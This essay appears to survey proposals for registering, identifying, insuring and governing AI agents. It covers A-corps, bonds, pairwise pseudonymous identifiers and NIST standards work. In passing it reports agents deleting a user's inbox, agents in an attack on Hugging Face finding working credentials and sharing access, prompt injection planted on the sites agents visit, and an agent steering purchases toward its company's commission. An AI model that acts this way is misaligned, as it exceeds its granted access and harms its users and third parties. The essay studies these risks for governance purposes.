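A register could help careful users get cheaper insurance. Customers would prefer insured agents, which would give more users a reason to register. Insurers would then have better records. This is plausible. According to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurance helped maritime trade and commercial nuclear power develop by pricing risk, limiting losses and spreading good practice.

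Insurers, however, are moving away from covering agents. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that insurers already carry much of the risk from agents without charging for it, because it falls under policies written for other things. A growing number of policies now exclude that risk. Agents' capabilities also appear to be improving faster than their reliability, which makes them harder to insure.

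A register would solve only part of the insurers' problem. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li describes how an agent running on OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Li says it was hard to reconstruct what the agent did and why, because such agents leave a thin audit trail and don't behave the same way every time. A register would have shown whose agent it was, which was already clear, but an insurer would have needed activity logs to find out why the agent deleted the emails.

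Agents built on the same model may also fail together. If 1,000 users each pay an insurer $50 a year, their premiums cover one $50,000 loss a year. If a faulty update caused a loss of that size for all 1,000 users on the same day, the claims would total $50 million. With a register that recorded each agent's model, the insurer could at least see how many of its customers' agents shared one.

### A company run by AI agents

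In *How to Count AIs*, also from March 2026, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a new kind of company for agents to run, called an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Humans own it, and the register discloses who they are. As with land, a change of ownership takes effect only once it appears on the public record.

An A-corp has its own assets, which could include money, stock, licences and computing power. It makes contracts in its own name, and anyone it harms can sue it. The owner gives a digital key to an AI manager, which can issue tokens with narrower permissions to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to 100 dollars. A national register would hold the matching public keys, so a bank could check an agent's signature within an estimated 100 to 300 milliseconds.

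Anything done with an A-corp's key would count as the A-corp's own act. An ordinary employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee went beyond the job, but an A-corp never could. Courts would therefore not need to tell one AI from another inside the company.

The owners have a financial reason to prevent the agents from causing harm, because a successful claim reduces the value of their company. Owners can lose more than their stake if they underfund the company, mix its money with their own, use it for fraud or direct an agent to do wrong. An owner who negligently built a harmful system would remain liable.

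Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect the agents to have their own reasons to avoid liability. They compare an agent with a Walmart employee who commits a crime that no manager could have foreseen. Punishing only Walmart would do little to deter the next employee, and they think that punishing only the owner would do little to steer an agent. An agent can't suffer, but it needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and an A-corp that has to pay damages has less of both. They therefore expect the AI manager to grant permissions narrowly and supervise the agents that hold them.

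They illustrate this with two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it has reason to let the other copy compare taxi prices, but not to let it spend the company's money freely. An AI manager that misjudges this will lose the money to agents with other goals, and the A-corp will fail. They argue that, over time, the surviving A-corps will be those whose agents work together consistently.

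Today's agents probably wouldn't respond like this, given how freely Claude handed out discounts in Anthropic's shop. Competition would eventually remove such a shopkeeper, but every A-corp that fails may leave customers unpaid. Arbel and his co-authors rely on these failures to improve the market but say less about who bears the cost.

Two governments have taken up similar ideas. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes Delaware's proposal, under which an AI agent would manage an "artificial intelligence company" with a single human or corporate owner. Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the scheme. The owner would have to keep the company adequately funded, and the company would have to log its activities. An owner who failed to fund the company,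 or who used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law, would lose the company's legal protection.

Delaware would confine these companies to a 30-month trial and exclude them from banking. A committee would decide which companies to admit. Each company would have to tell its customers that it was a test entity, when the test would end, and how to complain. Officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it.

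Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for "Automated Companies" in May 2026. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that agents will enter these systems anyway, and that it's better if they enter under names and with assets the law can reach. They criticise the bill for making companies liable for their agents without requiring the register, keys and disclosure of owners that a victim would need to find the right company.

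Their reply doesn't fully answer Harari, because an A-corp would also give an agent with hidden bad intentions a lawful way to accumulate money. In the longer article, they argue that courts could confiscate that money, and that an agent with a lawful way to prosper gains less from breaking the law.

### Registering the limits of an agent's authority

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from November, proposes registering agents without turning them into companies. Each agent would become a "legal object" tied to at least one identified person or organisation. A "smart legal instrument" attached to its registry entry would define what the agent may do, combining ordinary legal terms with rules that software checks before each significant act. For example, an instrument might forbid payments above 5,000 dollars without the user's approval.

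As with delegation tokens, authority can only narrow when an agent passes it on. Whoever is responsible for the first agent is also responsible for its sub-agents, even after those sub-agents stop running. Blycha and colleagues say that this prevents people from using short-lived sub-agents to avoid liability.

Registrants gain control over the agent and evidence of what it had permission to do. This evidence could matter if legislators impose strict liability, under which the responsible person pays even without being at fault. Blycha and colleagues worry that people would then avoid using agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They have not yet tested their design empirically, and it doesn't control agents whose users don't adopt it.

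### Who pays for a 50,000-dollar loss

Suppose a user with no savings has an agent that trades in second-hand kitchen equipment. The agent takes 50,000 dollars from a café for equipment it doesn't have, and spends the money on stock that proves almost worthless. The deployer did nothing wrong, and nobody involved has insurance. The table assumes a bond of 20,000 dollars under full registration, and an A-corp with 15,000 dollars in cash and saleable stock.

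| Scheme | Who pays the café | From what | What the café gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic registration | The user, in principle | Any future earnings | Nothing for now |
| Standard registration | Nobody, if limited liability protects the user | Nothing, unless the registered agent has assets | Nothing |
| Full registration | The surety | The bond | 20,000 dollars |
| A-corp | The A-corp | Its own cash and stock | 15,000 dollars |
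| Registered legal instrument | The user, in principle | Any future earnings | Nothing for now, unless the software stopped the sale |

Standard registration could leave the café worse off than basic registration, because limited liability would require it to persuade a court to pierce the veil before collecting from the user. Without limited liability, the café could win a judgment and collect if the user later found a well-paid job.

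The café can collect soon only from the bond and the A-corp's assets, because that money was set aside before the sale. The surety could ask the user to repay the $20,000, but would get nothing. A surety would foresee this and probably either refuse to issue the bond or ask for security that the user doesn't have, so this user could not complete full registration. That would protect the café if the café refused to send $50,000 to an agent without a bond.

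The Delaware scheme should work in much the same way. A user who couldn't fund the company would either be unable to join the scheme or lose the liability shield. The café is again best protected if the sale never happens.

This doesn't help people who never chose to deal with the agent. If the agent had instead damaged a neighbour's computer system, the neighbour would have had no chance to ask about a bond.

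### Owners who use the entity as a shield

Now suppose the user has $400,000 in savings. Without an A-corp, the café could recover its whole loss if a court found the user liable. But if the user puts $1,000 into an A-corp and lets it trade, the café can count on only $1,000.

Arbel and his co-authors reply that courts can pierce the veil of a company with so little money, and should be quick to do so because new entities are easy to create. They also note that owners often can't prevent what their agents do, so making them pay more wouldn't make them more careful. They would accept wider liability for owners, or even unlimited liability, if experience showed the need.

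The argument about prevention seems incomplete, because an owner who can't control an agent can still decide not to use it, or not to let it handle $50,000 of other people's money. Owners who bear the full loss have a reason to consider this. The café also wants compensation, whether or not the owner could have been more careful.

Piercing the veil is also a weak remedy for a loss of this size. The café would have to pay lawyers to argue about how much funding was enough, and the owner might already have taken the profits out of the company. Delaware's rule that a company must be adequately funded from the start is probably better, if officials set the amount sensibly and check it. Blycha and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving responsibility with the registrant, but give up the incentive that Werbach and the A-corp rely on.

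### Users who don't register

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib concede that voluntary registration won't be enough. Scammers have little use for limited liability because they don't expect to be found. Strangers who suffer accidents can't choose which agents they meet, and less sophisticated victims will fall for fake credentials. Some customers, such as money launderers, want anonymity, and others would rather not ask whom they are dealing with. Arbel and his co-authors therefore want the law eventually to require registration for AI agents that act publicly, with penalties for businesses that don't check. They suggest starting with high-risk fields such as finance and health care, which brings them close to Hadfield's position.

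Even honest users may see little to gain from registering. According to *How to Count AIs*, many American states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. Nay argued in 2023 that the law in several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. If so, an owner can already get limited liability and keep their name private. To attract these users, a register would have to offer something more, such as access to customers who insist on registration. Otherwise, legislators would have to stop allowing anonymous ownership, and the approach would no longer be purely voluntary.

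### The size of the bond

A bond may be too small to compensate every victim. If the agent had cheated ten cafés out of 50,000 dollars each, a 50,000-dollar bond would pay each café 5,000 dollars. The problem is worse for agents than for building contractors, because a contractor can abandon only a few jobs at once, while a user could run hundreds of copies of an agent under one bond.

A larger bond would shut out small users. If a surety charged 2 per cent a year, a 50,000-dollar bond would cost 1,000 dollars a year and a 1-million-dollar bond would cost 20,000. Someone whose agent earns a few hundred dollars a year selling second-hand furniture would buy neither. Werbach proposes matching the requirements to the risk, so this user could stay on a lower tier. But an agent that makes small trades can start making large ones within an afternoon.

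The bond could instead limit how much business the agent takes on. A smart contract could reserve part of the bond for each open sale. An agent with a 50,000-dollar bond could then take one order of that size at a time, and a second customer would see that no cover remained. This works only if every customer checks the remaining cover before paying, and it still wouldn't compensate victims who aren't customers.

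## The case against new identifiers and registers

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honour it. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. As Blycha and colleagues recount, the tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and rejected it. The customer did not need a register or identifier to win, because everyone knew the chatbot was Air Canada's.

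### Whether existing law is enough

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that AI agents are software and that the law should keep treating them that way. Desai teaches business law at Georgia Tech, and Riedl is a computer scientist there. They use agency law, which governs people who act on others' behalf, as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Identifiers are not their main subject, but if they are right, there is much less need for identifiers.

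Their main point is that an agent can do little without other companies' services, and those companies already want to know who their customers are. An agent that makes scam calls needs a telephone service, and common ones such as Twilio require an authenticated account. A paid service also has the customer's payment details. More than 1 trillion dollars of American online retail already relies on such arrangements. Providers have their own reasons to trace crimes and defamation back to a customer, so Desai and Riedl expect them to tighten these checks as agents spread. Someone who wants to stay anonymous has to disguise accounts and credit cards, as the operators of bot farms already do. An agent that controls a whole computer, as OpenClaw can, still meets the same login pages.

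Desai and Riedl also warn against treating agents as legal persons. They found Air Canada's defence predictable, and expect more companies to try it as people start to think of software as independent. Agency law could help those companies. Kolt notes an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents under the common law, and that a principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. If a court did treat a chatbot like an employee, the company could argue it had exceeded its authority. Even Hadfield and her co-authors, who want agents to have IDs, concede in AI Frontiers that existing law on liability, property and companies can provide accountability.

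A reader commenting on AI Frontiers pointed out that the EU's AI Act already assigns responsibility in some cases. A company that puts its name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties. The reader acknowledged that this rule covers only high-risk systems and does not help agents identify each other.

Rajagopalan also rejects personhood but supports registration. In the paper that Marginal Revolution excerpted, she argues that the question is whether the law can find a person, hold that person liable and suspend the activity, not what status an agent has. She sorts agents into three groups: those that one firm builds and runs, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. She then tests five kinds of liability on each group, including negligence, product liability and strict liability.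 All five fail for the third group because there is nobody to hold liable. Making such an agent a legal person would give plaintiffs a defendant to name, but the agent would have no representative, no assets and no procedure for shutting it down.

Her remedy borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. It combines registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime and a power to suspend it.

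Her three groups greatly narrow the dispute. Air Canada built or bought its chatbot and ran it under its own name, so a register would have added only paperwork. A register is most useful when nobody admits to running the agent, but only if services refuse unregistered agents.

### What existing law misses

Desai and Riedl's argument is weakest when several companies' agents work together, because an account identifies only the customer who opened it. Participants at an Institute for Security and Technology workshop on agents warned of a growing "traceability crisis", according to the institute's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*. Authentication and logging are designed for actions carried out by an identifiable human, but agents now work across tools and organisations in ways that can hide who started the work. If a travel company's agent books a hotel at the request of another firm's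 agent, the hotel's account records name only the travel company. A lawyer could work back from there, but might need a separate legal request at each step. Hadfield and her co-authors add that although investigators eventually traced the agents that attacked Hugging Face to OpenAI, a malicious operator that covered its tracks might be much harder to find.

Christina Lee of George Washington University raises the separate problem that an agent may not serve only its user. In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) describes the companies that design, build and market agents as "shadow principals". They have persistent and extensive influence over what an agent does, much of it hidden, even while the agent appears to act for the user. She argues that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform)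 Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the same term for platform providers and advertisers.

Desai and Riedl illustrate the problem with a user who tells an agent to buy a phonograph for less than 450 dollars. One shop sells the model for 300 dollars, but the agent buys it elsewhere for 350 because its company has a deal with the more expensive seller. Desai and Riedl report that the AI shopping service Daydream takes a 20 per cent commission. At that rate, the agent's company would earn 70 dollars on a purchase that cost the user 50 dollars more than necessary. The agent followed its instructions, and the user may never find out that they overpaid.

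Lee would adapt agency law to cover the companies behind the agent. Desai and Riedl would train agents to be loyal to their users and have them disclose whether they are acting on a user's behalf. Both sides think the current rules for human agents can't simply be applied to software, which narrows their disagreement.

Identifiers would do little to help in the phonograph case. An identifier that leads to the user would only point to the person who was overcharged. The "agent bill of materials" that Hadfield and her co-authors propose would at least list the model and the agent's provider, so the user would know whom to ask, but it wouldn't reveal the commission unless someone required the provider to declare it. Lee's argument is a good reason to doubt that existing law is enough, but it supports disclosing business interests more than giving agents identifiers.

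### How an identifier becomes a profile

Identifiers would also create a privacy risk. In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders could record where each identifier appears, much as cookies track people across websites. This could happen even if the ID contained no information about the user.

Suppose a teacher's agent presents the identifier 7Q2F to every site it uses. It buys nicotine patches and sleeping tablets from an online pharmacy, and later buys two books about leaving the teaching profession from a bookshop. Neither shop knows the teacher's name, and neither purchase reveals much. But if the shops compare records, or both sell them to the same advertising company, the identifier links the purchases. Anyone with both records can infer that one person is sleeping badly, trying to give up smoking and thinking of leaving a job. Any site that has both the identifier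 and the teacher's email address can supply the name.

Agent identifiers could make people even easier to track than cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. Each website normally sets its own cookie, so an advertiser has to place one on many sites to follow a person between them. The advertiser wouldn't have to do this if the person's agent used the same identifier everywhere.

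Someone with a profile of an agent could also use it to influence the agent's user. Chan and colleagues imagine advertisers who recognise a particular agent and feed it text designed to make it recommend their products. Political campaigns could try the same method to influence the user's vote, and governments could try to impose rules on particular agents. People who delegate most of their daily business to an assistant would be the most vulnerable.

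The researchers also expect pressure to attach more and more information to IDs. If certain patterns of activity often precede fraud, services will want data on those patterns and may start to rank users by them. Some users would then lose access because they resemble other people who abused the service. Chan and colleagues compare this to software for detecting toxic language, which can be biased against African American English. They add that such rankings could be unjust even if the information did predict fraud.

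Existing technical standards differ in what they reveal. Tech Policy Press describes two of them. Web Bot Auth shows a website which company operates a bot, so a shop that relies on it can't tell one company's thousand customers apart. The other, Coinbase's x402 protocol for payments by machines, identifies the user who authorised the bot through that user's cryptocurrency wallet, so any shop that accepts it can recognise a customer who always uses the same wallet. By December 2025, x402 had processed more than 75 million transactions.

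### Anonymity, targeting and theft

Linking agents to legal names makes these risks more serious. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity, or even the threat of it, could lead to doxxing (publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them), hinder whistleblowing and discourage people from expressing new ideas. A nurse whose agent sends a newspaper evidence of her hospital's billing fraud needs to be sure the hospital can't trace the agent to her. A promise that only authorised parties can look up her name may not reassure her if the hospital might persuade a court to authorise it. Chan and colleagues conclude that some uses of agents shouldn't require identity binding.

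Identifiers could also help attackers choose victims. If activity records tied to identifiers leaked, a thief could see which agents moved large sums and which websites they visited most. The thief could then plant prompt injections on those websites rather than on sites chosen at random.

A thief could instead steal the ID. IDs that rely on certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for keys on the web, would share those companies' security weaknesses. An agent with a long clean record would be the most attractive target, since services would check it less closely. Services and the police might then blame the owner for the thief's spam. Chan and colleagues say that everyone who can see an ID should ideally also be able to see whether it has been compromised. That would limit the damage once the theft was discovered, but it wouldn't help the owner prove who sent the earlier spam.

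### Services that admit only a few companies' agents

A service that can reliably recognise agents can also exclude them. Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, sued to keep out Perplexity's. Desai and Riedl report that a court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, partly because Perplexity had concealed that its agent was doing the shopping. They see this as evidence that websites will want to know when an agent is visiting, but an honest identifier would also have made Perplexity's agent easier to block.

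Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* uses the dispute to contrast two ways authority over agents could develop. If platforms set proprietary rules, agents could act only within each platform's closed system. Under open protocols, an agent could carry its identity between services, and each service could verify the agent's authority itself.

Open protocols alone would not prevent exclusion. Even with a common ID format, a bank might accept IDs from only three large deployers to avoid the work of checking more. Chan and colleagues worry that if agents with IDs come to deal mostly with one another, agents without them would be at a severe disadvantage, and users would have to accept all the drawbacks of IDs to take part. People who run open-source software at home would be among the first affected. The remedy has to come from rules on admission, such as a requirement that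 large services accept any ID that meets a public standard.

### Technical remedies for the privacy problems

Technical measures can address privacy problems better than they can address exclusion. Selective disclosure limits what each shop learns directly, but it doesn't prevent profiling if the identifier stays the same. The pharmacy and the bookshop could still match their records even if the ID showed them only 7Q2F.

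Hadfield and her co-authors propose keeping names from the shops by storing sensitive information with a neutral third party, which would release all or part of it only through due process of law if an agent caused harm. This would protect the name but, again, not the pattern of purchases. It would also put a great deal of information in one place, where hackers or governments could seize it.

Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers deal with the pattern itself. An agent uses a different identifier for each service, and each one is meaningless to everybody except the registry. Hadfield and her co-authors base their design on these identifiers. One way to produce them is

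identifier = F(agent's secret number, name of the service)

where F is a one-way function. The same inputs always give the same result, but nobody can work back from the result to the inputs. The pharmacy sees 7Q2F every time the teacher's agent returns, so it can offer a discount or block the agent. The bookshop always sees M9KD.

| | One identifier everywhere | A different identifier for each shop |
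|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy's record | 7Q2F bought nicotine patches and sleeping tablets | 7Q2F bought nicotine patches and sleeping tablets |
| Bookshop's record | 7Q2F bought two books on leaving teaching | M9KD bought two books on leaving teaching |
| If the shops compare records | They find one customer | They find two strangers, unless other details match |
| If both shops complain to an investigator | The investigator sees one agent | The investigator has to ask the registry |

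Pairwise identifiers don't stop two shops from matching a customer if both send parcels to the same address or charge the same card. They are therefore most useful for services that deliver nothing physical and take no payment, such as forums and search engines. A shopper would also need a payment method that hides the card number and a delivery service that hides the address.

### What an investigator loses

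Suppose the teacher's agent malfunctions, sending the pharmacy 3,000 malformed orders and filling the bookshop's review pages with nonsense. An investigator who receives both complaints can see that the same agent is responsible if it uses one identifier. With pairwise identifiers, one complaint is about 7Q2F and the other is about M9KD, so she has no reason to connect them.

This undermines one of the main arguments for IDs, that several complaints about the same ID would prompt a deployer to investigate. For example, a deployer might investigate any identifier that receives five complaints. If ten websites each complain once about the same agent under ten different identifiers, none reaches that threshold and the agent keeps operating. The websites also can't warn each other, because each knows the agent by a different identifier.

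The registry can fix most of this if complaints go to it instead. If it keeps the agents' secret numbers, it can take the pharmacy's name, run the function for every registered agent and see which one produces 7Q2F, so it doesn't have to record every website an agent visits. For 10 million registered agents, that takes 10 million short calculations, which an ordinary computer could finish quickly. The registry could then trace M9KD to the same agent in the same way, and tell the deployer that all ten complaints concern one customer. The telephone company in the scam case could still see that several callers had the same parent if each call carried the parent's identifier for that company.

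The investigator still loses time, and she needs to know which registry to ask. If agents can register with any of 20 registries, the identifiers should at least show which one issued them. She may also need legal grounds for her request, and it may be hard to show that an agent caused harm before she has connected the incidents. Registries would need a rule for such cases, such as letting investigators ask whether two identifiers belong to the same agent without learning whose agent it is. The teacher would stay anonymous until the investigator had a reason to ask for her name.

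If the secret numbers leaked, anyone who had them could link every identifier to its agent. Personhood credentials avoid this risk by preventing even the issuer from connecting a person's pseudonyms, but then nobody could trace an agent across services. Any design that lets investigators link identifiers to agents leaves some risk that a thief or a government could do the same.

Pairwise identifiers also hide good behaviour. If an agent has bought from the pharmacy for two years without trouble, the bookshop can't see that record. Services that can't see an agent's record may judge it by the company that made it, which probably favours the largest companies. The registry could vouch for the record without revealing where it came from, but the bookshop would then have to trust the registry's judgement.

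For everyday shopping and browsing, slower tracing seems acceptable if it makes profiles harder to build. A bank handling large transfers has a stronger case for knowing from the start who is responsible. Hadfield and her co-authors allow for both, since each counterparty would decide how much to check. The danger is that services will always ask for more information, because it is useful to them and users can't easily refuse.

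### Seals that mislead

A registration number could also mislead people who take it for a recommendation. The best evidence of how this can happen comes from TRUSTe's privacy seals. Edelman (2009) explains in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that a seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. He found that untrustworthy sites were more likely to carry TRUSTe's seal.

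In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman compared websites certified by TRUSTe with other sites, using a list of more than 500,000 popular websites and safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tests sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gives each web form its own email address and counts the junk mail that follows. It also installs the programs that sites offer on separate virtual computers and scans for spyware. Edelman reported that 5.4 per cent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. The gap remained after he allowed for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. Most certified sites were still safe, but a careful visitor should have taken the seal as a slight warning.

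Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also tested sites against standards that TRUSTe had never claimed to enforce, since TRUSTe's rules largely concerned privacy policies. For example, registering at one certified site led to 485 emails a week, which its privacy policy allowed. Edelman replies that users take such seals as a general sign of good practice. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures describe how demanding the process was, but they don't show that certified sites were safer than others.

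TRUSTe's incentives probably explain much of the result. The websites paid TRUSTe, so stricter standards would have driven customers away. Of 3,416 complaints since January 2003, none led TRUSTe to require a change, carry out an on-site audit or revoke a certificate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had co-founded TRUSTe, told the Federal Trade Commission that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. But a competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and appeared to have some value.

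Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive because some users learn slowly. Reputable companies join first, people come to trust the seal, and worse companies then profit from that trust. The same could happen to a register of agents if large, careful deployers joined first and scammers followed.

The comparison counts more heavily against certificates of good behaviour than against registration alone. TRUSTe vouched for how its customers behaved, whereas a registry that records who is responsible for an agent can check a passport or a company filing. But a shopper who sees "registered agent" at a checkout may not distinguish registration from certification. Private registries competing for registrants' fees would also have a reason not to check identities too strictly.

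## Work by NIST and technical standards bodies

Standards bodies write the common formats that a shop's software and an agent's software need when the shop asks the agent for identification. Since 2024 they have worked mostly on how a company can tell its agents apart from its staff, limit what each agent may do and show who authorised it. They have given much less attention to public registers and shared incident records.

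### NIST's two projects of early 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency that writes technical guidelines, which are mostly voluntary for private companies. In February 2026, two of its offices started work on AI agents.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the center will help industry write standards for agents, support open-source protocols and sponsor research on agent security and identity. In *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises voluntary guidelines and research on how agents can prove their identity to people and to each other. The motive is largely commercial. NIST fears that unless agents are trustworthy and can work together, companies will be slow to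 adopt them, and it wants the United States to stay ahead. Chan and Hadfield, by contrast, started from the harm that agents might do to strangers.

The other office, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), builds sample systems from products already on the market and publishes instructions for copying them. It proposed such a project for agents in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and asked companies and the public several dozen questions, many of which researchers had already tried to answer.

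| Question for commenters | Closest research proposal |
|---|---|
| What information does an agent's identity need, and should it change with the task? | The attributes in an agent ID |
| How can an agent prove that it has authority for a particular action? | Delegation credentials |
| How can a company link an agent's identity to a human's? | Identity binding |
| How can agents record their actions so that nobody can tamper with the record? | Activity logs |
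| What limits the damage after a prompt injection? | Structured permissions that the service enforces |

Some of Booth and colleagues' questions go beyond the research. One is how a system should decide who may see an answer that an agent produces by combining files. An employee may have permission to read each of 50 files separately, but the combined answer might reveal something the employee isn't supposed to know. Another is how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can predict what it will need.

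### Agents inside a company

The concept paper covers agents that a company uses on systems it controls. Booth and colleagues suggest demonstrating agents that help staff with calendars and documents, analyse security data, or write and release software. They postpone work on agents from untrusted outside sources and agents that individuals run for themselves. The project would therefore not cover the agent that spammed the film forums or the traveller's agent at the airline's checkout.

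Identifying and controlling agents is much easier for a company that runs them itself, because it can give each one an identifier, decide which files it may open and switch it off. A shop can't do any of this with a visitor's agent.

Booth and colleagues propose using existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect. They list four others:

- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to find and use outside tools and data. It relies on OAuth for permissions.
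- SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity. SPIRE, the software that implements it, checks what the program is before issuing one.
- SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems at once. A company could use it to cancel a retired agent's access everywhere.
- Next Generation Access Control represents a company's access rules as a graph of users, files and their attributes, and can change the rules when something happens.

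SPIFFE and SCIM deal with identifying agents, and the rest mainly with permission. None of them includes a field for past incidents.

### What commenters told NIST

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Ryan Galluzzo, who runs NIST's digital identity programme, discussed them at a conference later that year, as reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He said respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, and more wanted to adapt them. He also said that standards are usually more mature by the time his colleagues start a project like this.

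The preference for adapting standards is unsurprising, because some respondents sell software built on them. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), for example, describes the digital identity toolmaker's experience with systems that others could adapt for agents. The respondents may still be right, since companies have already tested these standards on a very large scale, but people who might be harmed by someone else's agent probably had little part in the consultation.

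A few commenters asked NIST to look beyond companies. In *Re*, the pseudonymous author astral100 (2026) recommended decentralised identifiers, which holders can prove are theirs with a secret key, without depending on a provider such as Google. The comment cites the AT Protocol, which underlies the social network Bluesky, as a working example on an open network.

Two industry coalitions focused more on what happens after an agent fails. According to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, they want organisations to be able to reconstruct events, assign responsibility and distinguish what the human intended from what the agent did. Their argument is similar to the case for activity logs, although it concerns organisations that investigate their own transactions.

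In April 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI, a separate industry group, recommended in *Agentic Identity and Access Control* that each agent have a short-lived, unique identity linked to claims that others can check, such as a signature of its current code and model. Systems would check both again before every critical operation, so if someone replaced the model in a payment agent, the agent's next payment would fail. This would let a company isolate an altered copy quickly. The idea resembles the Agent Identity Document in *VET Your Agent*.

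### Bad habits that agents make worse

In August 2026, Galluzzo and his colleague Bill Fisher drew on the comments in a blog post, NIST's *Back to the Future*. They argue that companies are repeating old security mistakes in their hurry to use agents:

- People give agents their own passwords. Records then can't show whether the person or the agent did something.
- Developers equip agents with access keys that never expire, and leave the keys in settings files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it.
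- Agents on a user's computer often act under the user's own account, with all of the user's permissions.
- Agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests.

Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. They think companies can already do much of this with SPIFFE and OAuth. Consumer agents are harder, because a shop has no control over how a visitor's agent identifies itself. If the visitor has given the agent a password, the shop may not know it is dealing with an agent. They conclude that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

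An agent that has its own identity may still use someone else's credentials. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports a case where agents have already found credentials. In it, John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents discovered working credentials and shared access information with one another. Fiske's group had planned to extend its existing identity risk framework to cover agents, but decided that agents needed a separate one, partly because they can leave usable credentials behind when they stop.

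### Ten principles and an unfinished guide

On 27 October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles. Booth wrote it with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and should be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. It should leave a record it can't alter, and humans should step in when the stakes are higher.

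The principles also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. This is why the airline, not the agent, enforces the traveller's 120-euro limit. NIST agrees that guardrails (safety rules for the model itself) are not enough on their own.

Unlike the February paper, the October principles cover consumer agents as well as companies' own agents. Tracing an agent to whoever launched it also sounds like what Hadfield wants. But under a guideline, nobody has to open the records to a stranger the agent has harmed, and whoever launched the agent may be known only by an account name.

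NIST acknowledges that current technology can't fully satisfy all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with sample designs and lessons from the laboratory. The web page for the NCCoE project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use in place of "AI".) In November, the description of a talk by Galluzzo still called the demonstration project "planned".

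In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. This is the finished document closest to the subject, though it isn't specifically about agents. The guidelines should help protect agents' tokens too, but they don't settle how to identify an agent.

### The OpenID Foundation's paper

The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit, maintains OpenID Connect. In October 2025, it published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the paper in which South distinguishes an agent that impersonates its user from one that acts with delegated authority. It is a white paper, not a standard or a draft of one. It explains how to secure today's agents with existing tools and sets an agenda for problems those tools don't solve.

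The paper favours delegation because a service can then tell an agent from its user. For more autonomous agents, it leaves open how to manage access at scale and how authority should pass from one agent to the next.

Authenticated delegation has the clearest influence here of all the research proposals, because the same person led both the research framework and the white paper. A Stanford page by South and colleagues presents the two together. The OpenID Foundation has since taken part in NIST's consultations. In March 2026, a subgroup that studies threats to agents wrote the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), which answers a separate request about agent security.

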